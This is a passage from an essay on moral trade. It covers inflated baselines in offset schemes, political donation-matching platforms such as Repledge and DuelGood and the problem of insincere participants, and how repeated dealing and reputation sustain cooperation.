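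The risk also depends on how public the offer is. A private deal between two friends gives strangers no reason to start eating meat, because they never hear about it. A website that advertised $400 for a year without meat could encourage many people to start so that they could be paid to stop.

But Victoria lacks some of the tools researchers used to expose inflated credits. The researchers had years of satellite images and could compare dozens of sites with similar land.

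### Defaults that are harder to inflate

One remedy is to base the default on what people did before they knew about the scheme. If Victoria pays only people who were eating meat before anyone heard of her offer, nobody can start eating meat to qualify. The timing matters. Carbon Pulse reports that a study by the research group RFF found that some factories increased refrigerant production between 2001 and 2004, the years used to set their baselines, and later received too many credits. Other factories received too few, and the study concluded that the errors may have canceled out overall.

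Past conduct can be a poor guide even when nobody has manipulated it. New government policies greatly reduced deforestation in Brazil between 2004 and 2012. West and colleagues note that Brazilian projects whose baselines relied on earlier, higher rates probably took credit for some of that decline. A new law can have the same effect before it comes into force. Some European makers of nitric acid earned credits for reducing emissions that regulations would soon limit anyway. In a German lawsuit over such a project, the court accepted that factories would probably have started reducing emissions before the deadline.

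Comparison groups can account for these changes. If forest loss falls across a whole region, it falls in the comparison areas too, so a project gets no credit for the decline. West and colleagues recommend this approach but warn that someone could deliberately damage the comparison forest to make a project look better. Some projects also have no similar land nearby, or may last longer than the forest used for comparison.

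West and colleagues suggest that government agencies could set the baselines instead, which would give project developers less opportunity to inflate them. This wouldn't help much if the government were also the seller, as Brazil is in its deal with Norway. Kollmuss and colleagues found that oversight by the host country alone was not enough to ensure that Joint Implementation credits represented real emission reductions.

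Buyers could also discount every claim. If only 6 percent of forest credits are real, someone who wants to offset one ton could buy about 16 credits. But the discount would apply to honest projects too. They would earn about a sixteenth of what their reductions were worth, and many would drop out, as the owners of good used cars do. Dishonest sellers could respond by inflating their claims further.

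With credits at €10 and destruction costing up to €1 per credit, it would take a discount of about 90 percent to remove the waste-gas projects' profit from making extra waste. If the same discount applied to nitric acid plants, whose projects Kollmuss and colleagues considered generally sound, they would receive only €1 per credit. One method of reducing their emissions cost an average of €0.89 per credit, so it would barely be profitable. Another cost €3.18 and would lose money. Limiting each factory's credits to its earlier rate of waste would remove the reward for making more without cutting the price paid to everyone else.

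A buyer can also pay for good conduct regardless of what the person would otherwise have done, as the Ugandan program did. If Victoria paid $400 to anyone who spent the year as a vegetarian, including people who already were, nobody would need to take up meat to qualify. But each additional vegetarian would cost her more, because she would also be paying the existing ones. If she paid one existing vegetarian for every four people who gave up meat, each additional vegetarian would cost $500, still less than the $800 she thinks the year is worth. If the two groups were equal in size, the cost would be $800 and she would gain nothing.

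Between individuals, an easier precaution is to propose the deal first and without warning. If Victoria approaches someone who has never heard of moral trade, that person has had no reason to change what they eat in preparation. She should be more careful with a stranger who comes to her, says he is about to start eating meat, and asks to be paid not to.

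## Platforms that cancel opposing donations

Rebecca and Christopher traded only because an onlooker happened to know what both were planning. A matching platform arranges such trades between strangers. It collects pledges to opposing causes, pairs them and sends the paired money to charity.

A company called Repledge asked the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which oversees US federal campaign finance, whether it could legally run such a platform. In the example in the FEC's *AO 2015-08* (2015), supporters pledge $1,000 to Candidate X and $700 to Candidate Y. The platform pairs Y's $700 with $700 of X's and sends the $1,400 to charities the donors have chosen. X gets the remaining $300 and Y gets nothing, so X is $300 ahead, just as if everyone had donated directly.

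Each X supporter's share of the unmatched money is proportional to their pledge. If 10 people pledge $100 each to X and 20 people pledge $20 each to Y, 60 percent of the money for X is unmatched. Each X supporter then gives $60 to X and $40 to charity, and all of the Y supporters' money goes to charity.

The effect of a late pledge depends on which side it joins. If the two sides have pledged $1,000 and $700, another $100 would change the result as follows.

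| Late pledge | Charity gets | X gets | Y gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,400 | $300 | $0 |
| $100 to X | $1,400 | $400 | $0 |
| $100 to Y | $1,600 | $200 | $0 |

A $100 pledge to either side changes X's lead by $100, as a direct donation would. But only a pledge to the side that is behind adds money to charity, and it adds twice the amount pledged.

Repledge planned to run fund drives lasting one or two weeks. It would place a hold on each donor's credit card, and the FEC's *Advisory Opinion 2015-08* (2015) notes that donors could not take back a pledge after that. Repledge would then publish how much went to each candidate and charity so donors could check the matching. As with escrow, nobody would have to pay first and hope the other side follows.

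### From Repledge to DuelGood

Eric Zolt, a tax law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, founded Repledge with two colleagues. They first asked for the FEC's approval in 2012, but the commissioners did not have the four votes needed to answer. In November 2015 the FEC approved the plan for the two main candidates in the 2016 presidential election, but Repledge never got past testing.

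Accounts differ on what stopped it. Pelc reports that the founders ran out of money, and that they put the cost of running the platform in 2012 at $2 million, mostly for a system to take credit card payments. Eric Neyman, a Columbia University graduate student who hoped to revive the idea, writes in *Getting money out of politics and into charity* (2020) that Zolt and a colleague, Jonathan DiBenedetto, told him the main obstacle was legal. They said the political parties would probably sue a company that took their money, and a court might interpret the FEC's ruling differently. Zolt guessed that a similar platform would cost about $250,000.

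Repledge would have struggled to recover either sum. It planned to charge about 1 percent of each pledge, so it would have needed $25 million in pledges to earn $250,000, and $200 million to earn $2 million.

A lawyer who read Neyman's proposal, but had not studied the case closely, thought the legal risk was manageable. A candidate who sued would pay the legal costs and look bad for shutting down a site that helped poor people. The opposing candidate would benefit just as much without paying anything.

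Neyman and two other students called their version Pact. According to Neyman's *Status update* (2021), they emailed about 2,000 campaign donors to gauge interest. About 12 percent opened the email and five people answered the survey. Three said they would use the platform, but only one of them also wanted to hear when it was ready to take donations. The team had calculated that the emails would be worth their cost if one in every 400 led to such an answer, or five in all.

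All five were Democrats. That would matter less for an ordinary charity, but a matching platform can match only as much money as the smaller side pledges. Political consultants also told the team that donors would worry about Pact stealing their money, and that Pact would need prominent supporters from both parties to reassure them.

Pact eventually ended, mostly because it was nobody's first priority, Neyman explained in an April 2025 comment on *Thoughts on the Double Impact Project*. About once a year, someone trying to build the same kind of platform asks him what he learned.

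The Double Impact Project collects pledges to donate to the Republican and Democratic parties. The party with more pledged gets the excess, and the rest goes to what Double Impact describes as charities that both parties support. As of April 2025, the platform had attracted little use. One guess in the post Neyman commented on was that it had not yet earned a reputation. Another was that donors like to say they gave to their party, and a donation through a scheme that might send the money elsewhere takes longer to explain.

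DuelGood, a nonprofit, pairs opposing causes instead of candidates. If one person gives $100 to Planned Parenthood, which provides abortions, and another gives $100 to Focus on the Family, a Christian organization that opposes abortion, DuelGood sends the $200 to a fund run by the charity evaluator GiveWell. Shortly after the launch, its founders were still asking for advice on which causes to pair and how to reach donors.

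### What people say they would do

Few people have used these platforms, but at least 73 percent of Pelc's survey respondents accepted each deal he described. He designed the surveys partly to find out who might have used Repledge.

Pelc's respondents were more enthusiastic than the people Pact contacted. Pact sent 2,000 emails and found one person who wanted to take part. The two responses are not directly comparable, since most of the people Pact emailed never opened the message, and Pelc's respondents didn't have to trust a new website with their credit cards.

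The respondents to the first survey, who considered a deal over either party donations or abortion, gave these as their main reasons to hesitate.

| Main reason to hesitate | Party deal | Abortion deal |
|---|---|---|
| The other person might not keep the deal | 305 | 256 |
| People should not make deals based on political or moral beliefs | 160 | 189 |
| Organizations on my side are more effective | 136 | 155 |
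| I would be betraying my beliefs | 44 | 140 |
| None of the above | 477 | 382 |

A platform that holds the money can largely address the fear that the other person will break the deal, but it can do less for people who feel they would be betraying their beliefs. That worry was three times as common with abortion as with political parties.

Pelc also tried to make the deals seem more normal by first telling some respondents how members of Congress trade votes to pass each other's bills. These respondents were less willing to accept a deal than those who read about how a bill becomes law. The effect was stronger among people whose other answers put moral rules ahead of good outcomes, and it disappeared among people who put outcomes first. This may matter for how platforms describe themselves. In 2021, Neyman thought Pact's best pitch was to talk about "making a deal" with a donor on the other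 side, which might remind some people of Congress.

Pelc's *Moral Trade Under Polarization*, a newer version of the paper, uses the same surveys and adds that taking part in a moral trade may make people more tolerant of their opponents. In the earlier draft, respondents who heard that their partner had accepted the deal seemed slightly warmer toward the other party, but the difference was not statistically significant. A single imaginary deal may be too weak a test, and Pelc suggests studying people who repeatedly make real trades.

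Pelc's list left out the chance that the other person would have given to charity anyway, and DuelGood's founders hadn't thought of it either.

### The insincere participant

When DuelGood's founders asked for criticism, a reader described someone who mildly favors gun rights but was already going to give $100 to GiveWell's fund. This person can give the $100 through DuelGood instead and say it would otherwise have gone to a gun rights group. DuelGood pairs it with $100 from a supporter of gun control and sends both donations to GiveWell. The first person gives up nothing, while the supporter of gun control gives up a real donation to their cause without preventing one to gun rights.

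The first person is an insincere participant, someone who joins a trade by promising to do what they would have done anyway. Some such participants may not realize they are misleading anyone, since they are giving real money to a good charity.

DuelGood's founders replied that the result might still be good overall, because GiveWell's charities get an extra $100 as long as one person in the pair is sincere. That is true for anyone who cares mainly about those charities. But the supporter of gun control joined to stop a donation to gun rights, and would have done better by giving to gun control directly.

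How many insincere participants can a sincere donor tolerate? Suppose she and her partner each put in $1. She values a dollar to her own cause at 1, a dollar to the opposing cause at −1, and a dollar to charity at w.

If her partner is sincere, their donations would have canceled out without the platform, which is worth 1 − 1 = 0 to her. With the platform, charity gets $2, which is worth 2w to her, so she gains 2w.

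If her partner is insincere, then without the platform her own dollar would have gone unopposed and her partner's would have gone to charity. That outcome is worth 1 + w to her. The platform again gives her 2w, so she loses 1 − w.

Let q be the share of partners who are sincere. On average, she gains if

2wq > (1 − w)(1 − q)

which simplifies to

q > (1 − w)/(1 + w)

| Worth of a charity dollar compared with a dollar to her cause (w) | Share of sincere partners she needs (q) |
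|---|---|
| 0.1 | More than 82% |
| 0.25 | More than 60% |
| 0.4 | More than 43% |
| 0.5 | More than 33% |
| 0.75 | More than 14% |

Rebecca values $1,000 for Oxfam at 4 points and $1,000 for gun rights at 10, so her w is 0.4. She could use a platform where almost six in ten partners were insincere. Someone who cared four times as much about gun rights as Rebecca does would have a w of 0.1 and could accept fewer than two insincere partners in ten.

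In Pelc's model, w is the value of a dollar for the parks (α) divided by the strength of partisan feeling (γ). Strong partisans have a low w, so they need the most assurance about their partners and are the first to leave a platform with many insincere participants. They are also the partners that everyone else should want, because they are the most likely to have donated to their cause without the platform.

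The condition also helps explain why so many of Pelc's respondents said yes. Pelc told them that the other person meant to give to the opposing cause, so q was 1. Anyone who sees any value in the charity then gains, provided both sides keep the deal. If Pelc had said that four in ten partners would have given to the charity anyway, only people with a w above 0.25 would have had a reason to accept.

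### How sincere donors leave

The share of sincere partners depends on who decides to join. Each sincere donor who leaves makes the platform worse for those who stay, much as owners of good cars make Akerlof's used-car market worse when they withdraw from it.

Suppose each side has N potential sincere donors, whose values of w are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each side also has S insincere participants, who always join. Everyone pledges $100, and the two sides are identical, so all the money is matched.

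A sincere donor joins if w is above (1 − q)/(1 + q). Because w is spread evenly, the number who join on each side is

2qN/(1 + q)

For the platform to settle, q must equal this number divided by the total number of participants, which is the same number plus S. As long as S is less than 2N, some sincere donors stay and the solution is

q = (2N − S)/(2N + S)

Suppose each side has 100 potential sincere donors and 100 insincere participants. If all the sincere donors join at first, half of all partners are sincere. Donors whose w is below one-third then lose on average, so they leave, and about 67 remain. Now only 40 percent of partners are sincere, so donors whose w is below 0.43 leave too. That leaves about 57, and donors keep leaving until each side has 50 sincere donors, who make up a third of its participants.

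The table compares this case with other numbers of insincere participants. The last column shows the average gain, in dollars to each donor's own cause, across all 100 potential sincere donors, including those who stay out.

| Insincere participants on each side (S) | Sincere donors who join (out of 100) | Share of partners who are sincere (q) | Average gain per potential donor |
|---|---|---|---|
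| 0 | 100 | 100% | $100 |
| 50 | 75 | 60% | $45 |
| 100 | 50 | 33% | $17 |
| 200 | 0 | 0% | $0 |

Every two insincere participants drive out one sincere donor, so none are left when S reaches 2N. The benefit falls much faster than the number of sincere donors. With 100 insincere participants on each side, half of the sincere donors still take part, but five-sixths of the benefit is gone.

The platform's own figures would not show this. The platform sends $20,000 to charity with no insincere participants and $40,000 with 200 on each side, but all of the $40,000 would have gone to charity anyway.

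Nobody knows how many insincere participants a real platform would attract. The proposals for Pact and DuelGood appeared on a forum for people who already care about giving to effective charities, which is a likely place to find such participants. But several readers told Neyman that they wouldn't use his platform because they never donate to campaigns. They could have joined and doubled their gifts to charity, but the idea either didn't occur to them or didn't appeal. The illustration also assumes that sincere donors know q. If they overestimate it, they will stay longer and lose money without realizing it.

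### Forwarding the unmatched money

A critic of DuelGood suggested that it collect the money in advance and forward it to the donor's named cause if it found no match. Repledge, Pact and the Double Impact Project were designed to do this. A sincere donor loses nothing under this arrangement, because the money would have gone to that cause anyway. But an insincere participant who wants to help GiveWell's charities risks paying for a gun rights campaign instead.

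Suppose such a person doesn't care about guns and puts in $100. Charity gets $200 if a sincere partner turns up and nothing if nobody does, compared with $100 from a direct gift. If all partners are sincere, the gamble raises more for charity on average than a direct gift only when the chance of a match is above one-half. If 60 percent are sincere, the chance has to be above about 63 percent.

But insincere participants can choose which side to join. In the FEC's example, every dollar pledged to Y is matched because Y is behind. Someone who cares only about charity can pledge to Y at little risk, and each $100 pledged sends $200 to charity. A commenter on *Thoughts on the Double Impact Project* pointed out this incentive, and a left-leaning reader of Neyman's update said he would route his usual donation through the Republican side if he expected more money from Democrats. A platform could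 keep the totals secret until each drive ended, but that would do little good if everyone knew that most of its users were Democrats.

The critic of DuelGood also described two ways around the remedy. In the first, someone plans to give $500 to a gun rights group and $500 to GiveWell. She puts $500 into DuelGood, waits to see where it goes, and gives her other $500 to whichever of the two didn't get it. Both receive what she had planned. But if she was matched with a supporter of gun control, that person has given up a $500 donation and got nothing in return.

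The second requires a friend's help. A person who cares only about charity pledges money to gun rights, sees that no match is coming, and gives a friend the same amount to pledge to gun control. DuelGood pairs the two pledges and sends all the money to GiveWell. If a real supporter of gun control makes a matching pledge first, that supporter's money goes to GiveWell too. Otherwise the person loses nothing.

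Forwarding donations also creates legal problems. A charity that can receive tax-deductible donations generally can't pass them on to political groups, and many of the groups DuelGood would want to pair are political. This restriction could prevent direct donations to candidates and make donors lose their tax deductions.

### Sending only half to charity

Neyman suggested sending only half of the matched money to charity and letting the candidates keep the rest. In the FEC's example, charity would get $700 instead of $1,400, X would get $650 and Y would get $350, so X would still be $300 ahead.

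For someone who cares only about charity, this removes the reason to join. If they pledge $100 and find a sincere partner, $50 from each of them goes to charity. Charity receives the same $100 they could have given directly, and it receives less if they find no match.

However, the remedy makes the platform worse for sincere donors, as the table shows for one who puts in $100 and has a w of 0.25.

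| | All matched money goes to charity | Half goes to charity |
|---|---|---|
| Her gain if her partner is sincere | $50 | $25 |
| Her loss if her partner is insincere | $75 | $100 |
| Share of sincere partners she needs | More than 60% | More than 80% |

Her gain halves because charity gets half as much. Her loss grows because $50 of the insincere partner's money now goes to the cause she opposes, whereas all of it would have gone to charity without the platform. In general, she needs q to be above 1/(1 + w). The remedy helps her only if it keeps out enough insincere participants to make up for the smaller gain and larger loss.

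Neyman admits that it wouldn't keep out people who care mostly about charity but have a slight political preference. Such a person still gets $100 to charity, as they would by giving directly, but their preferred candidate also gets $50 and the opponent loses $50. This moves the race $100 in their favorite's direction for free.

By 2021 Neyman doubted that the remedy was worth its cost to charity. He thought a token share for the candidates, such as 5 percent, might be enough to discourage liberals from pledging to a Republican just to double their gifts. Since a $100 pledge could still send $190 to charity, they would have to be deterred mainly by their dislike of giving $5 to a Republican, not by the lost money.

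### Records and pledges of sincerity

A platform could ask for evidence, such as past political donations or proof of party membership. A reader who suggested this to Neyman warned that it would leave fewer people to match.

Asking for records could still be worthwhile even if it excludes some sincere donors. Suppose a platform has 100 potential sincere donors and 100 insincere participants on each side, and asking for records excludes 40 of the sincere donors and 90 of the insincere participants. If the excluded sincere donors have the same spread of values as the rest, the platform settles at 55 sincere donors on each side, up from 50. The share of partners who are sincere rises from 33 to 85 percent. The average gain across all 100 potential sincere donors, including the 40 excluded, rises from $17 to about $47.

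But the woman who gives $500 to gun rights and $500 to GiveWell every year would pass the test easily. The platform could catch her only by checking what she did afterward. It could partly do this for donations to federal candidates, because campaigns must try to collect and report the names of people who give them more than $200 in an election cycle. Repledge planned to pass these details on to the candidates.

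A platform could search campaign finance reports for members who found a match and then gave to the same candidate directly. The search would miss small donations and gifts to many nonprofits with political aims. It could also lead the platform to accuse honest people, since a member who gave another $300 might have planned to give $400 and redirected only $100 of it.

Another reader proposed that DuelGood ask donors to pledge that they are redirecting money they would otherwise have given to the named cause. DuelGood could then count only those donors when it reported how much political money it had canceled. The founders had a similar idea of asking donors whether they were redirecting a political donation, making a new gift or giving what they had already planned to give GiveWell.

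Anyone willing to mislead a partner can sign a false pledge, but a pledge might work on people who haven't noticed the problem. If half of the 100 insincere participants on each side dropped out after reading it, the average gain would rise from $17 to $45. The pledge would cost the platform almost nothing. DuelGood's founders promised to explain the problem on their website and conceded that the idea may not be viable at scale if enough people exploit it.

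### Changing what happens without a match

*A simple idea for making donation matching counterfactual* proposes a harsher approach to a related problem, which is that some donors promise to match other people's gifts to a charity when they would have given the money anyway. The donor would lock digital currency into an automated contract that sends the money to the charity if someone matches the gift in time and destroys it otherwise.

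The person who matches the gift can then be sure that the charity would have got nothing from the contract without them, but the donor might still have given the money directly if the contract had never existed. The donor could also ask a friend to provide a match just before the deadline, as in the second way around DuelGood's remedy. The cost would be even higher for political donations, because sincere donors would lose money they wanted their own side to have.

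One of Neyman's readers suggested drawing insincere participants to a second market instead of trying to keep them out. There, people who think one charity is far better than another could pay the second charity's donors to switch. Someone who cares only about charity could do more good in this market than by pretending to support a candidate, so they would have no reason to join the political platform. But the new market would have its own insincere participants, because a donor could claim to be about to support the second charity to attract an offer.

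### When equal donations don't cancel out

All these calculations assume that equal donations to opposing campaigns cancel out exactly. A commenter on the Double Impact Project invented an example where they don't. A campaign with $10 million gets 85 percent of its supporters to vote, and one with $8 million gets 70 percent, so the first leads by 15 points in turnout. If a platform cancels $8 million on each side, the first campaign has $2 million left and gets 50 percent to vote, while the second has nothing and gets 25 percent. The first campaign's lead grows to 25 points, so supporters of the second would have been better off without the platform.

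One of Neyman's readers proposed dividing the remaining $2 million in the original ratio, about $1.11 million to $0.89 million. That would help the poorer campaign, but the richer side's supporters might refuse because their lead would shrink from $2 million to about $0.22 million.

Paul Christiano, a computer scientist, addressed the same difficulty in *Repledge++* (2016). His version adds a fund to offset unmatched contributions, so donors have a reason to take part even if a dollar is worth more to one candidate than to the other. It also gives donors a new reason to lie, since they might claim to care more about charity than they do in order to steer money to their candidate. Christiano still considered the scheme feasible, and Neyman's team was running a small informal trial of it in 2020.

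Neyman expects unequal effects to matter only if a platform handles a large share of all campaign money. Donors would also have a stronger reason to avoid a platform that large. Another commenter imagined two campaigns whose supporters had canceled $1 billion on each side. If one donor then gave $1 million directly to one of the campaigns, that money would pay for all the advertising in the race.

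## Repeated dealing and reputation

A donor on a matching platform may never meet the same partner twice, but Victoria and Paul renew their deal every year, so each can punish cheating by refusing to continue. Ord points out that checking up on each other turns a one-shot prisoner's dilemma into a repeated one of unknown length. If both expect enough future rounds, both have a reason to keep their promises.

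### When the threat of stopping is enough

Suppose each side's act is worth v to the other side and costs c to perform, so each gains v − c in a year when both act. The discount factor δ is a number between 0 and 1 for how much next year counts relative to this one. It can stand for impatience, for the chance that the deal will still be running next year, or for both. If the two sides keep the deal indefinitely, each gets

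(v − c) + δ(v − c) + δ²(v − c) + … = (v − c)/(1 − δ)

Someone who cheats gets v this year without paying c. If the other side always notices and never deals with them again, they get nothing more. Keeping the deal is at least as good as cheating if

(v − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ v

which simplifies to

δ ≥ c/v

Paul's vegetarian year is worth $800 to Victoria, and her side of the deal costs her $400, so she needs a δ of at least 0.5 for keeping the deal to be worth as much to her as cheating. If her δ is 0.9, keeping the deal is worth $4,000 to her and cheating is worth $800.

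Now suppose the other side notices cheating only with chance d each year. By cheating this year, Victoria saves c. With chance d she loses the rest of the deal, which is worth δ(v − c)/(1 − δ) to her today. She does better to keep her promise if

dδ(v − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ c

or, rearranged,

d ≥ c(1 − δ)/(δ(v − c))

With the same numbers, d must be at least $40/$360, or about 0.11. Paul's figures are half as large (the donation is worth $400 to him and his diet costs him $200), so his thresholds are the same. His matter more because it is hard to check whether he keeps to his diet. If Victoria has a 20 percent chance each year of catching him, her threat to stop is enough, and he doesn't have to put money in escrow.

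These figures assume that neither would have acted without the deal. Suppose Victoria thinks there is a 40 percent chance, in any year, that Paul would have been vegetarian anyway. The value at stake for her falls from $800 to $480, and her yearly gain falls from $400 to $80. She still saves $400 by not donating, so the required d rises to $400/$480, or about 0.83.

| Chance the other side would have acted anyway | Value at stake for Victoria | Her yearly gain | Chance of being caught that keeps her honest |
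|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $800 | $400 | 11% |
| 20% | $640 | $240 | 19% |
| 30% | $560 | $160 | 28% |
| 40% | $480 | $80 | 56% |
| 45% | $440 | $40 | Even 100% is too low |

Doubt about what the other side would have done anyway therefore makes a deal worth less to the person who doubts. It also weakens that person's motive to keep the deal, because they have less to lose if it ends. If Paul had the same 40 percent doubt about Victoria's donations, her 20 percent chance of catching him would no longer be enough to deter him.

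### A known last round

The threat to stop dealing has no force in the last round. If both sides know which round that is, the reasoning that undid Rebecca and Christopher's final $100 payments also applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Victoria and Paul avoid this by leaving their deal open-ended. A fixed three-year deal would make their defaults easier to judge, but it would give Paul no reason to keep his promise in the third year. They could renew one year at a time without settling how many renewals there will be.

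Even an open-ended deal can have a last round that both sides foresee. If Paul knows that Victoria's doubts about his default grow each year, as in the earlier example, he can predict when she will stop.

In theory, a little uncertainty is enough to make cooperation possible again, as *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves. The number of rounds only has to fall slightly short of common knowledge, which would require both sides to know it, know that the other knows it, and so on.

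Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, kept the number of rounds fixed and made one player slightly unsure about the other. Suppose Victoria thinks there is a small chance p that Paul always plays tit for tat, which means he starts by cooperating and then copies her previous move. If Paul is instead a calculating player, he can imitate a tit-for-tat player. The first time he cheats while she is cooperating, she learns that he is calculating, and both then cheat until the end. So while many rounds remain, he does better to keep imitating tit for tat, and she does well to cooperate.

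The number of rounds in which anyone cheats has an upper limit that depends on p but not on the length of the game. With Victoria and Paul's payoffs and no discounting, the proof guarantees that a calculating Paul will copy her faithfully while more than 2 + 8/p rounds remain. If p is 10 percent, that is 82 rounds. The guarantee is useless for a deal with one round a year but could matter for one split into hundreds of small payments. Kreps and colleagues note that their limits are loose, so cheating may start much later.

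Even if Victoria knows that Paul is only pretending, he has a reason to continue as long as he isn't sure that she knows, and she gains by acting as if he had fooled her. In another version, each player thinks the other might prefer returning cooperation to exploiting it, as a conscientious moral trader might. Cooperation can then last until near the end, but only if each player expects the other to cooperate.

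### Mistaken accusations

If Victoria ends the deal whenever she believes that Paul has cheated, a false report can end a good deal. Let e be the chance each year that this happens to an honest Paul, and let d now be the chance that she accuses him in a year when he cheats. An honest Paul expects the deal to be worth (v − c)/(1 − δ(1 − e)), and he has a reason to stay honest if

(d − e)δ(v − c)/(1 − δ(1 − e)) ≥ c

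With no false accusations, the deal is worth $2,000 to him. With a 5 percent chance of one each year, it is worth $1,379, and Victoria needs a 21 percent chance of catching him, rather than 11 percent, to deter him. She could suspend the deal for a while instead of ending it, but that would deter him less.

| What Victoria does after an accusation | Chance of catching Paul that she needs | Value of the deal to an honest Paul |
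|---|---|---|
| Ends the deal for good | 21% | $1,379 |
| Suspends it for three years | 51% | $1,783 |
| Suspends it for one year | Even 100% is too low | $1,914 |

If she rarely catches him, she can't safely be forgiving. In laboratory games, though, people become more forgiving when mistakes are possible. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2018) reviews experiments in which a computer changed one in eight of the players' choices. Strategies that overlooked a first offense or returned to cooperation after a punishment accounted for about 74 percent of play, compared with 47 percent when the computer changed nothing. In another experiment, each player received a private report of the other's choice, and the report was wrong one time in ten. Experienced players still cooperated in 61 percent of first rounds, compared with 65 percent when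 they could see the choices exactly.

### What people do in laboratory games

The review also tests the thresholds. It pools data on 2,415 participants from 15 papers, who played prisoner's dilemmas for money with the same partner until a random draw ended the game. The chance of another round serves as δ. Participants then started again with a new partner, so they could learn from experience.

The table shows the estimated share of players who cooperated in the first round of games where cooperating cost a player a third of what the other player gained.

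| Chance of another round (δ) | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.895 | 62% | 69% | 81% |

In repeated games, the prospect of future rounds strongly affects how experienced players behave but hardly affects beginners. Someone making their first moral trade may be more like a beginner.

Passing the δ threshold makes cooperation more likely but doesn't guarantee it. In the seventh game, 49 percent cooperated when δ was high enough to make cooperation worthwhile with a partner who would stop cooperating after the first defection, and 14 percent cooperated when it wasn't. Among the games that passed the threshold, cooperation rates ranged from very low to very high.

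Dal Bó and Fréchette explain much of this variation by the risk of being the only one to cooperate. Suppose Victoria thinks there is a chance q that Paul will cooperate until she cheats, and that otherwise he will cheat from the start. If she cooperates until he cheats, she expects q(v − c)/(1 − δ) − (1 − q)c. If she cheats from the start, she expects qv. Cooperating is better if

q ≥ c(1 − δ)/(δ(v − c))

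This is the same threshold as for d. With her original numbers, she needs to give Paul only an 11 percent chance of being a cooperator. In one experiment with equivalent payoffs and the same δ of 0.9, about 70 percent of players cooperated in the first round of the seventh game.

The 40 percent doubt about defaults raises the required q to 56 percent. In the experiments, cooperation was uncommon once the required q passed one-half. Only 16 percent of players cooperated in the first round of the seventh game, compared with 56 percent of players when the required q was lower. These players were anonymous and had made no promises, so friends would probably cooperate more, but the comparison suggests how much a doubt of that size could reduce cooperation.

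In the more recent *Facing the Grim Truth*, participants played against robots. Cognitive differences between participants predicted how well they played and how many errors they made, while other personal differences predicted a persistent lean toward cooperation. Some broken promises may therefore be lapses of attention, which is another reason not to end a deal after the first offense.

### From one partner to many

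People who trade with a new partner each time can't punish a cheat by refusing to deal again, but others can refuse to deal with the cheat. Anomaly (2017), in *Trust, Trade, and Moral Progress*, argues that it is hard to thrive by merely seeming trustworthy where people deal repeatedly and news of cheating spreads easily.

In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, Kandori (1992) proved that a community can sometimes cooperate even if its members hear nothing about trades other than their own. Suppose the members of a club each trade with a random, anonymous partner every month and learn only what that partner did. Each member cooperates until a partner cheats them, then cheats every later partner. Cheating therefore spreads through the club until it reaches the person who started it. If members are patient enough for the size of the club, this prospect deters them from cheating. Kandori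 also showed that a community can achieve any outcome that benefits all its members if everyone carries a label that is updated by a fixed rule according to their conduct.

The version without labels is fragile, since one misunderstanding can set off the collapse. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) describes ways to restart cooperation after small errors, but people who always cheat are a worse problem. If each member has even a slight chance of being one, cooperation almost disappears in a large enough group, however patient everyone else is. Members of a large group already expect some habitual cheats, so one more barely changes how the rest behave, and a member who starts cheating loses very little.

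Knowing partners by name solves this only if the same two people meet often. Otherwise, members need to hear about people they haven't dealt with. Wolitzky reports that gossip can supply this information if partners tell each other what they think of everyone else before they trade.

Laboratory experiments support this. In one covered by Dal Bó and Fréchette, with the same δ and relative payoffs as Victoria and Paul's deal, players changed partners at random every round within groups of six or 14. After a little experience, they cooperated about as rarely as people who play only once. In another experiment, players in groups of four could see what each member had done. When players met a new partner in the second round, 89 percent cooperated if that partner had cooperated with someone else, and 62 percent if the partner had cheated. When they met the same partner again, 96 percent cooperated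 if that partner had cooperated with them, and 40 percent if the partner had cheated them. Players punished partners who had cheated someone else, but less than partners who had cheated them.

Mutual friends can also connect strangers. Wolitzky describes a model, studied in two shantytowns in Lima, Peru, in which people repay loans to protect their friendships. In the model, a chain of friends can support a loan only as large as the value of its weakest friendship. If Victoria wanted to trade with a friend of Carol's who valued Carol's friendship at $300, Carol's introduction could secure a promise worth up to $300, provided Carol would find out if her friend broke it.

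Online marketplaces use ratings instead of gossip. Paul Resnick, Richard Zeckhauser and two colleagues measured the value of a good record in a field experiment on eBay, published in 2006. An established seller offered matched lots of vintage postcards under his usual name and under new names he had created. Buyers were willing to pay about 8 percent more under the established name. In a smaller test, one or two negative ratings did not noticeably reduce what buyers would pay a new seller.

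For ratings to work, buyers must report honestly, and sellers must not be able to escape a bad record. Some eBay sellers used to retaliate against negative ratings by rating the buyer negatively, until eBay stopped this in 2008. A cheat can still escape a bad record by returning under a new name, unless newcomers have to accept worse terms until they have built up a record. A matching platform would face the same problems, and partners could report only whether a member's money arrived, not what the member would otherwise have done with it.

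### The Maghribi traders

The best-known historical example is the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who did business around the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. They sent goods to agents in distant ports who could easily steal them or lie about the price. Thousands of documents survive from the Geniza, a synagogue storeroom in old Cairo. The economic historian Avner Greif used them to argue that an agent who cheated one merchant lost the business of the others too.

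*The Maghribi traders* (Greif 2012) describes the case of Abūn ben Sadaqa of Jerusalem, who was accused of embezzling another trader's missing money. According to Greif, merchants as far away as Sicily then stopped using him as their agent. Abūn complained in a letter that "no one has been repudiated as much as I have been."

Edwards and Ogilvie (2011) reject this account in *Contract enforcement, institutions, and social capital*. They argue that none of Greif's examples shows a coalition of traders who punished cheats together, and that the Maghribis used the courts to enforce their agreements. *Did Avner Greif Misread the Geniza Documents?* (2008), a blog post about an earlier draft, reports their further objection that letters traveled too slowly and unreliably for a whole community to punish anyone.

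Greif replies that he never denied that the Maghribis used courts. Among the cases his critics cite, he counts only four disputes with agents that went to Jewish courts, and none that went to Muslim courts. His critics took one letter to mean that Abūn's accuser had gone to a court of law, but Greif says the original word, *majlis*, could mean any place where people gathered.

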